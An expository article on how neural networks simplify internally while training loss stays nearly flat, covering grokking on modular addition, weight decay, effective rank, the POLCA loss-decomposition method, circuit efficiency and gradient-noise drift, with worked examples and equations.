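# Internal simplification of neural networks while the training loss stays nearly flat

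## Background: one loss value, many possible networks

A neural network simplifies internally when some measure of its internal complexity falls during training. This can happen while the network's average error, or training loss, hardly changes, so the loss curve that people usually watch gives almost no sign of it. Most of what researchers know about this simplification comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, and the evidence from language models is newer and more limited.

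A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply a signal on its way from one unit to the next. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower a loss: a number for how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the training loss as an average over the n examples in the training set:

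L_train(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between them. The loss on all the data the network could be given is a different quantity, and usually nobody can compute it. The test loss estimates it by taking the same average over examples the network never trained on.

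The training program periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. A loss curve plots the aggregate loss, or the average loss over all examples, against the number of training steps. A plateau is a stretch of the curve in which a specified loss changes little compared with earlier stretches. The loss has to be specified because the training loss can stay flat while the test loss is still rising.

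A network with a million parameters is a point in a million-dimensional space, and a loss curve records only the loss at that point. Many points have the same loss, and the networks at those points can differ in more than one way.

### Same loss, different networks

Zhao gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. The training set holds three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these three answers has a training loss of zero, and so does the rule of addition. For the unseen sum 2 + 4, the rule gives 1 and the table has no entry, so the test loss distinguishes the two solutions, which the training loss cannot do.

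Language models show a milder version of this. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of up to 3 billion parameters trained with either a standard optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, or a modified one that favours updates that are similar across the different sources of training text. The two groups ended with nearly the same pretraining loss, yet at 3 billion parameters the modified optimizer improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15%. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already found that after the pretraining loss converged, later checkpoints from the same run did better on other tasks than earlier ones.

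*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the loss on held-out examples still ranked fine-tuned models by quality, provided that the models shared a base model, a dataset and a training recipe. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with higher quality. With a correlation as weak as −0.38, the loss could miss many differences between models.

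Even two networks that give the same output for every possible input can differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by ordinary gradient training. The networks were small enough to draw each hidden unit's response as a picture, so they could be compared unit by unit. In the gradient-trained network, information about a single concept was scattered across disconnected and partly redundant pieces. The evolved network had much less of this. The researchers conjecture that large models have the same defect, but the skull comparison is not enough to establish that.

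### A model with two weights

The smallest case fits on half a page. Take a model with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by both:

f(x) = uvx

Suppose the correct output always equals the input, so the product uv should be 1, and let the loss be (uv − 1)². The settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss. Both compute f(x) = x for every x, including inputs outside the training set. The curve uv = 1 connects them, and every point on it has zero loss. This curve is the model's zero-loss set, the set of parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly.

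Now measure the two settings. The squared weight norm is u² + v², which gives 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). Sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when somebody nudges the parameters, takes a little calculus. The second derivative of the loss is 2v² in the u direction and 2u² in the v direction, and the mixed derivative is 4uv − 2, which equals 2 wherever uv = 1. Together they form the second-derivative matrix, or Hessian:

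| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | 2v² | 2 |
| v | 2 | 2u² |

Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is 2(u² + v²), which equals 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.01 to v raises the loss to 0.0001 from the first point but to 0.01 from the second, a hundred times as much.

The determinant of the matrix is 4u²v² − 4, which is zero everywhere on the curve, so one of the matrix's two eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) is also zero there. This eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, in which the parameters can move without raising the loss.

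| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Function | f(x) = x | f(x) = x |
| Squared weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| Directions free of curvature | 1 | 1 |

A measure of complexity can fall without any change in the function a network computes. For example, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would move the model from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). The norm and the trace would each fall by 98%, but the model would still give the same output for every input.

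Real networks can also compute the same function with different weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive signals on and block negative ones. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged. But the choice of α can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. A raw sharpness figure therefore depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled.

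The two-weight model is also simpler than most. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) considers a product of any number of weights, where again every setting that minimizes the loss has the same product. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), the balanced setting, with all factors equal, has the lowest sharpness. When the weights are matrices, the result depends on how sharpness is defined. According to *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025), the flattest solutions are balanced under a trace-based measure, but need not be when sharpness means only the curvature in the direction of greatest curvature. For u and v, the two definitions agree because the second eigenvalue is zero.

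### Four senses of simplification

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that models with similar loss can differ substantially in effective complexity, because different parameters can implement the same function. Complexity has no single agreed meaning here, so simplification is best defined as a fall in a named measure. The measures in use correspond to four senses of complexity.

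The most basic form of simplicity is smaller weights, usually measured by the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The norm is about 1.4 for the setting (1, 1) and about 10 for (10, 0.1).

A network can also come to use fewer directions. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs can act along up to 128 independent directions, but nearly all its strength may be in a handful of them. The singular values of the layer's weight matrix measure the strength in each direction, and the effective rank summarizes them as a count of the directions in use. If k singular values are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. It can also be computed for activations, the signals inside the network.

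A more mechanical kind of simplicity is having fewer or sparser working parts. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. A network becomes simpler in this sense when it loses a redundant circuit, or when a computation starts to use fewer connections. Kumar and colleagues' gradient-trained skull network would count as complex because several of its parts do what one part could do.

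Finally, networks with the same loss can differ in degeneracy, the freedom to change parameters without changing the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy near a given parameter setting, and a lower LLC means more freedom. Description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network well enough to keep its loss, is a related measure. Where many neighbouring settings do equally well, specifying the network takes fewer bits because its parameters need less precision.

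These measures of simplicity need not change together. When the weights move from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), the norm falls sevenfold, so the model is much simpler by that measure. The other measures stay the same, because each layer is a single number and uses one direction throughout, both weights remain necessary, and there is still one free direction.

Measures of simplicity can also move in opposite directions. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97 and kept training it long after it answered every test question correctly. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the effective rank of the first layer fell from 115.1 to 104.8, but the norm of that layer rose from 726 to 1,040, and the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the test accuracy rose from 65 to 89. The strongest direction had roughly doubled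 in size while the weaker ones stayed the same. This made the spectrum more lopsided, which lowered the effective rank even though the layer had discarded nothing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes other work in which the norm often grows while a model learns to generalize.

### Modular addition and grokking

The standard experimental case is modular addition with a larger modulus, P. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to P − 1, and must return the remainder of a + b after division by P. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that it is a number.

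In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used P = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind language models) on a random 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with weight decay. Accuracy on the training questions quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the test questions stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%.

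This late climb is called grokking, which means that a network generalizes to unseen data long after it has fitted the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named it in *Grokking*. In their most extreme run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to get the other half right. It showed very little sign of generalizing in the first 100,000 steps, and its test loss rose for most of them. The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another of their tasks, when 25 to 30% of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

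Zhao defines the grokking delay as the step at which test accuracy first passes a threshold, divided by the step at which training accuracy does. This ratio is about 1,000 for Power and colleagues' division run. Mehendale and Chopra followed 29 transformers that grokked and seven that had only memorized their training data when the run ended. All 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000, so the delay was at least 26 for the fastest and at least 84 for the slowest. The delay depends on the threshold chosen. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) uses 90% test accuracy, and separately records the later step by which the effective rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. Grokking and the end of simplification are separate events, so a checkpoint saved at grokking may be a poor guide to the network after simplification ends.

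Modular addition suits this research because everything about the task is known. The training and test questions come from the same finite table, and the correct rule fits on one line. Researchers can therefore examine how a trained network computes its answers and compare that with the rule. Nanda and colleagues used this approach to divide the training run into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Even on this task, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks can learn different algorithms.

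Language-model pretraining differs from these experiments in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings apply directly to pretraining.

### Questions for a training run

Someone with saved checkpoints and a loss curve that looks flat has three questions to answer, in order. The first is whether the loss is really flat. An average loss can stay constant while some of the losses it averages change abruptly, and a flat training loss doesn't imply a flat test loss. If the loss is flat, the second question is whether the network's answers are changing on some inputs or only its parameters are changing, as on the curve uv = 1. The third is which measure of simplicity to use, since norm and effective rank can disagree about whether the same layer became simpler over the same steps.

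It is only worth asking after that whether the change forecasts anything, such as better test accuracy or a new ability. This is the hardest of the four questions. A forecast has to come before the event, but Barez and colleagues found that in nearly all the demonstrations so far, researchers studied the finished network, chose a measure that fit it, and then traced that measure back through the saved checkpoints.

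## Checking that the loss is really flat

The first step is to state whether the loss that looks flat is measured on training or test data, and whether it is averaged over all examples or over one group, such as computer code or French text.

The next step is to report how much that loss changed during the stretch and over the whole run. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The validation figures come from photographs not used in training.

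| Epoch | 50 | 100 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 10.4% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Weight norm, last layer | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.9 | 27.54 |

From epoch 2,000 to epoch 4,000, the training loss fell by 0.00007, less than a thousandth of its total fall since epoch 50, so the second half of the run looks flat on a plot with linear axes. But that drop was 70% of the loss remaining at epoch 2,000. The loss also fell by 70% between epochs 50 and 100. Both intervals double the training time, so the two drops look the same on a plot with logarithmic axes.

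A logarithmic step axis has the opposite fault, because it squeezes the end of training. In a run of 100,000 steps, the last 10,000 take up a tenth of a linear axis but less than 1% of a logarithmic one that starts at step 1. A late drop is easy to miss on the logarithmic axis, so the loss is worth plotting on both.

Language models also tend to look flatter than they are. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that with both axes logarithmic, the loss curve is close to two straight lines that meet early in training, at around step 5,000. After the break, the loss at step T is roughly

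L(T) = L_d (t_d / T)^r

where t_d and L_d are the step and the loss at the break. The exponent r was 0.013 for their smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and 0.053 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. Each doubling of the number of steps therefore lowers the loss by about 0.9% in the first case and 3.6% in the second. An ordinary plot makes this look like levelling off, but nothing special is happening at any point along the second line. A plateau worth explaining should be flatter than the trend around it.

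*Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020), a mathematical study of simple networks, defines a plateau as the period when the logarithm of the loss falls at less than half its final rate. The one-half threshold is arbitrary and the final rate is known only after training, but a numerical rule like this lets other people check a claim that the loss is flat.

### What an average can hide

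Suppose a language model learns a skill that helps with one token in 200, a token being a word or piece of a word. On each of those tokens the skill saves 1 nat, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. That is a large improvement: it multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7, for example from 10% to 27%. But the average loss falls by only

1 nat × 1/200 = 0.005 nats

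OLMo-7B ended training with a loss of about 2.03 nats, so the skill would have changed its average loss by a quarter of one percent. At the rate given above, doubling the training time lowers that loss by about 0.07 nats, roughly fifteen times as much.

Noise can hide a change of this size too. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) treats the observed training loss as an underlying loss plus random noise that averages to zero. If the losses of single batches vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the average of 100 batches still has a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, as large as the change itself. Evaluating every checkpoint on the same held-out text removes the noise that comes from drawing different examples.

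In real training many such small drops overlap. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the losses of individual tokens in more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that has a high plateau, a quick drop and a lower plateau. Many tokens' losses dropped early, and progressively fewer dropped later. Placing one standard drop at each measured time and adding the drops together closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell. The fit assumes one main drop per token, so it can't prove that learning is stepwise. Better evidence comes from training the same model with different random seeds. In the examples the paper shows, a given token's loss dropped at about the same time in every run.

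If the average loss stays flat while the loss on many tokens changes, it must rise on some tokens to offset the falls on others. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss fell notably on 26% of them, rose on 12%, stayed low on 51% and stayed high on 11%.

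Mircea and colleagues measure the cancellation with a single number. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints, then

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 when every token's loss changes in the same direction and 1 when the increases and decreases cancel exactly. Around the break in the loss curve, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of a token's change fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. The change in the average loss is that size multiplied by 1 − D, so it shrank from 0.375 to 0.025. Greater cancellation reduced it by a factor of 10, and smaller token changes reduced it by a factor of 1.5.

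A high D doesn't prove that the model is learning anything, because random fluctuations in token losses also cancel out. Lin and colleagues saw many token losses fluctuate without settling. It helps to compare checkpoints that are further apart and to check that the losses on the same tokens keep moving in the same direction.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, find the groups whose changes in loss cancel by recording the loss on every training example and picking out those where it rose or fell most in the last step. In an image classifier, one pair of groups was images of aeroplanes against a blue sky and images of other things against a blue sky. A step that strengthened the link between sky and aeroplanes lowered the loss on the first group and raised it on the second, and the next step did the reverse.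 Because the groups were small, these swings barely changed the overall loss until they grew large enough to make it spike.

### POLCA: splitting the loss by example and direction

Even the loss on a single token can hide a change, because the token may depend on two skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address this with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). They divide each token's loss among directions in parameter space, then look for tokens that improve together along one direction.

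The method first chooses the directions. At regular checkpoints, it computes the Hessian of the training loss, removes the part covered by directions already chosen, and takes the direction of greatest curvature in the rest. Some of these directions only reflect parameters bouncing back and forth, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss rises over the run. The remaining directions form a small training subspace, with at most 50 directions for a network of 9 million parameters.

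The next step works out how much each direction contributed to each token. For a token x, a direction b and two successive checkpoints with parameters θₜ and θₜ₊₁, the contribution is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

Each contribution is the slope of the token's loss along b multiplied by how far training moved the parameters along b. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, which makes little difference in practice. Suppose the parameters move 0.1 along each of two directions, and the token's loss has a slope of −2 along one and +2 along the other. The contributions are −0.2 and +0.2, so the token's loss stays the same although both movements affected it. The token's projected loss along b is the sum of its contributions along b from the start of training.

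Finally, a clustering algorithm groups tokens whose projected losses follow similar curves. It does this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several groups. The researchers call a breakthrough hidden if it comes, on average over the group, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. They date it by the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the projected loss and Δ a fixed number of steps. They describe this as the start of the breakthrough. For a falling loss, though, the formula as printed peaks where the drop levels off, and finding the start requires the opposite sign.

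One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000 of 10,000. Some digits of the answer need a carry from the column to the right, and the test checked whether POLCA would cluster those digits separately from the rest without being given the labels.

| Basis for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
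|---|---|---|
| Each token's ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Clustering the ordinary losses recovered the position of a digit but not carrying. Random directions isolated carries nearly as well as high-curvature ones, so most of that gain comes from splitting the loss by direction, whichever directions are used. The late breakthroughs, however, depend heavily on the choice of directions. Known labels provide a check on the clusters for carrying, but there is no similar check on the timing of the breakthroughs. The researchers chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task, so 97.3% is a favourable figure.

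For English, they trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. They kept 26 of the 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and its projected loss moved in the opposite direction to that of similar phrases in lists. They refined these labels by hand, so this result is weaker than the one for carrying.

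Nobody has yet shown that POLCA works on a large model. It needs Hessian calculations and closely spaced checkpoints. For the addition task, the paper's text gives a checkpoint interval of 20 steps, but its table of settings gives 5.

### Confidence, step size and checkpoint spacing

A loss can also fall when a network is only becoming more confident. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. The network computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once the right answer has the highest logit on every training example, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by 3, the loss is 0.049 nats. Doubling both logits cuts it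 to 0.0025 without changing the network's answer.

This probably explains much of the second half of Soudry and colleagues' run. The training error was already zero, but the weight norm kept growing. The validation loss rose by 17% while the validation error stayed at 8.9%, because the loss penalizes mistakes more heavily when the network is more confident in them. For linear classifiers, the researchers prove that the norm grows with the logarithm of time while the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. The direction of the weights also keeps improving slowly, so growing confidence isn't the only reason the loss falls. They advise watching the validation error to decide when to stop. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports a similar pattern in another image classifier, where training examples were still moving into the highest confidence range after training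 accuracy reached 100%.

Growing logits can also produce a false plateau. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number well below 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) report in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that when the right answer's logit is far enough above the others, the computed loss becomes exactly zero and the gradient for that answer vanishes. In their modular addition runs without weight decay, generalization stopped when this began. Computing the probabilities in 64-bit precision postponed the problem, so recomputing a saved checkpoint's loss in 64-bit is a quick test for this kind of plateau.

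A large step size can keep the loss high by making the parameters bounce across a steep valley while they progress along its floor. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, show that this progress appears in the loss when the step size is reduced. One way to check a suspected plateau is to start a short side run from a checkpoint at each end of it, lower the step size quickly in both, and compare the final losses.

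Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely changes can be timed. The training program usually logs the loss at every step, but researchers can measure the network's internals only at checkpoints, where a copy of the network was saved. Two changes that fall between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous, so with checkpoints every 5,000 steps, a lead time of 1,000 steps can't be measured. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) raises the possibility that this happened with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. BERT's ability to use contexts of several different lengths seemed to improve all at once, but the checkpoints were further apart at that point in training.

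### Hidden learning and hidden simplification

A network can change in two ways while its loss looks flat. In hidden learning, its answers improve on some inputs, as when the addition model learns to carry. In hidden simplification, a measure of its internal complexity falls, though its answers may stay the same.

Learning that doesn't show in the loss should still be visible in the network's output. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The counts of real and misspelled words in its output changed abruptly when it began to form coherent words, but the training and validation losses did not change abruptly.

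POLCA mainly detects hidden learning, because it only computes changes in the loss on individual examples. In the two-weight model f(x) = uvx, the slope of the loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. The product in POLCA's main formula is therefore zero in every direction as the weights move along the curve from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), even though their norm falls sevenfold. POLCA might detect a network replacing one computation with another, if the effects along two directions cancelled, but it wouldn't show which computation was simpler. That requires a measure of the network itself, such as the LLC. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the LLC to divide training into stages, including some in which the LLC falls.

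A practical test is to run two checkpoints from the same plateau on the same inputs, including some unlike the training data, and compare both their probabilities and their top answers. If only the probabilities differ, the cause may be growing confidence. If the top answers differ and the later checkpoint's are better, the network has learned something, and it may have simplified too. If the outputs agree closely and a complexity measure has fallen, the evidence points to simplification without learning, at least on the inputs tested.

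## What drives simplification when the loss does not

The loss has no slope on the zero-loss set, so it does not move the parameters there. If a complexity measure keeps falling, some other part of the training procedure must be moving them. The main candidates are weight decay, the randomness of the updates and the size of the steps. A practitioner controls all three and can test them with branches, which are runs that start from the same checkpoint on the plateau and differ in one setting. If the measure falls at a different rate in one branch, the setting changed in that branch affects simplification.

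### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength λ pulls both weights of the model f(x) = uvx towards zero. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights follow

du/dt = −2(uv − 1)v − λu

dv/dt = −2(uv − 1)u − λv

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v gives the rates of change of u² and v². The loss contributes the same amount to both, −4(uv − 1)uv, so it cancels out of the difference:

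d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²)

Without weight decay, u² − v² never changes, and a run that reaches the curve uv = 1 at (10, 0.1) stays there. Weight decay shrinks u² − v² as exp(−2λt), so it falls from 99.99 to 1 in ln(99.99)/(2λ), or about 2.3/λ, time units. The weights are then close to (1.27, 0.79), and the squared norm has dropped from 100.01 to about 2.24, compared with a minimum of 2 on the curve.

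The loss isn't exactly zero along the way, because decay holds the product uv slightly below 1. With λ = 0.01, the loss rises from about 10⁻⁸ near (10, 0.1) to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ near (1, 1) as the network simplifies. Near (10, 0.1), an error in uv shrinks much faster than the imbalance u² − v², at a rate of 200 per time unit compared with 0.02.

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proves a general version for smooth networks with enough parameters to memorize their data, trained on squared error with very weak weight decay. Once the parameters reach the zero-loss set, they stay close to it. Near the set, the loss gradient is perpendicular to it, so only weight decay moves the parameters along the set, in the direction that lowers their norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the updates matched this direction best during grokking.

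In the uv model the drift never changes the function, but in other models it can. Musat trains the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights (−1, 1). Within about 10 steps the weights are near (0, 2), so the model fits the example but computes 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about (1, 1), and the model can then add numbers it wasn't trained on. Weaker decay gives a lower training loss but makes this second phase take longer.

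This works because the rule with the smallest weights happens to be the right one. If the true rule had been y = 2x₂, weight decay would have turned the model's correct prediction at (0, 2) into a wrong one. The training loss and the norm would have been the same in both cases.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, separates the two kinds of free direction. Some directions leave the output unchanged on every input, like the curve in the uv model. Others leave it unchanged only on the training examples, and only movement along these can produce delayed generalization. For models that are linear in their parameters, Kim also calculates how many steps k such a component takes to shrink from size A to size ε:

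k ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(A/ε)

Here η is the step size (learning rate) and β is the momentum, the fraction of each update that carries over into the next. The formula applies when decay enters through the gradient, so that momentum amplifies it. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly, so the factor 1 − β disappears. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and β = 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes about 4,600 steps when decay enters through the gradient and 46,000 when it is decoupled. Two training programs with the same λ can therefore simplify at very different speeds.

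In Kim's modular addition runs, the grokking delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes. The theory assumes squared error and updates computed from the whole training set. It doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam or explain why test accuracy jumps abruptly.

One way to test whether weight decay drives the simplification is to run branches with λ set to zero, half its original value and twice its original value. If it does, the complexity measure should stop falling when λ is zero, and the other two branches should trace the same curve when plotted against λ times the number of steps. Very large changes to λ can give misleading results. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a study in which networks with too little decay fitted the training data but didn't generalize,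 while too much decay kept them from forming the representation they needed.

Weight decay cannot explain a fall in complexity that continues at λ = 0. It also cannot explain some cases of grokking, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that in its model, generalization can arrive late without any weight decay. Adding weight decay to that model can change the delay or prevent the model from reaching a chosen level of test performance.

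### Circuit efficiency

Musat's result explains why the norm falls, but not why a network with smaller weights should generalize better. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma, Shah and colleagues, offers an explanation for networks trained with cross-entropy loss. Larger logits keep lowering that loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance.

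A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Suppose a network contains two circuits that answer every training question correctly, one by memorizing the answers and the other by computing the general rule. If the general circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the other can produce the same logits with a smaller weight norm. If the general circuit also forms more slowly, the result is grokking, in which the network memorizes first and switches to the general circuit later.

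The researchers checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all questions and another that was correct only on the training questions. Each table's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, as in the uv model, and the starting values of these numbers determined how quickly the table gained strength. When the general table was slower but more efficient, the simulation grokked and the total norm fell. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When the two tables grew at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

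The general circuit should be more efficient only when there is enough data. It needs no extra weight to fit a new training example, since it already gives the right answer. A memorizing circuit needs more weight to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect that size, because it doesn't enter the comparison.

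Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to learn. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit, while networks that used almost only the general circuit needed the same norm at every dataset size. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some general ones.

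A more surprising prediction is that grokking should be reversible. The researchers trained networks on the full table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new or conflicting examples. The researchers call this ungrokking. As predicted, the curves for different weight decay strengths almost coincided, and results were similar on other tasks.

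Near the critical size, a network might also settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalize only partly. This clearly happened in at least 6 of 200 runs, one of which reached a test accuracy of 83%. The theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them, so they are weaker evidence for it than ungrokking is.

Below the critical dataset size, memorizing takes a smaller weight norm than generalizing, so the theory implies that during ungrokking, weight decay would lower the norm and destroy generalization together. A falling norm could therefore accompany better or worse test accuracy, depending on how much data the network has.

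The explanation depends on weight decay, and the researchers call it incomplete because grokking can happen without it. They suspect that some other pressure besides decay also favours efficient circuits. They note that modular addition has an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. A language model combines many circuits that differ in learning speed and efficiency, so a similar shift there might be gradual. Experiments that fix the weight norm test its role more directly.

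### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a few randomly chosen examples, so the updates scatter around the true gradient. The uv model shows how this scatter, though random, can move a network steadily in one direction.

Suppose each training step adds a small random error to the correct answer, and let e be the gap between uv and this noisy target. One step of size η changes u by −2ηev and v by −2ηeu. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

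(u² − v²) after = (1 − 4η²e²) × (u² − v²) before

Only the square of e appears, so errors in either direction shrink the imbalance. With η = 0.005 and e = 0.1, each step removes a millionth of it. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 would remove about a ten-thousandth, a hundred times as much. Halving the step size η halves the effect of decay per step but cuts the effect of noise to a quarter.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a general version in the limit of a very small learning rate η. SGD takes on the order of 1/η steps to get close to the zero-loss set and on the order of 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance along it. With η = 0.01, that is roughly 100 and 10,000 steps, up to constants that depend on the network.

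Noise keeps knocking the parameters off the valley floor, and the slope of the loss pulls them back. If the valley is narrower on one side of the current position than on the other, these small displacements don't quite average out, and the parameters drift slowly and steadily along the floor. The loss doesn't oppose this drift because it is flat in that direction.

The type of noise determines what the drift reduces. With random errors in the labels, the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian, which moves the uv model towards (1, 1). Noise of equal strength in every direction instead lowers the product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues and adds a random walk along the set of minima. Both analyses follow a single path through parameter space, whereas the Bayesian account of simplification compares whole regions by weighing their loss against their degeneracy.

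Lower sharpness can also mean a simpler function. Li, Wang and Arora consider a regression problem with d possible inputs, only κ of which matter, and write each coefficient as a difference of two squares, u² − v². Lowering the trace of the Hessian then favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples to find the right solution, while ordinary gradient descent from large starting weights needs on the order of d. For d = 10,000 and κ = 50, κ ln d is about 460.

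The drift requires persistent noise. In the uv model, the imbalance stops shrinking when e = 0. Ordinary batch noise also vanishes once a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly. The drift then continues only if something keeps individual errors from reaching zero, such as noisy labels or steps too large for the network to settle.

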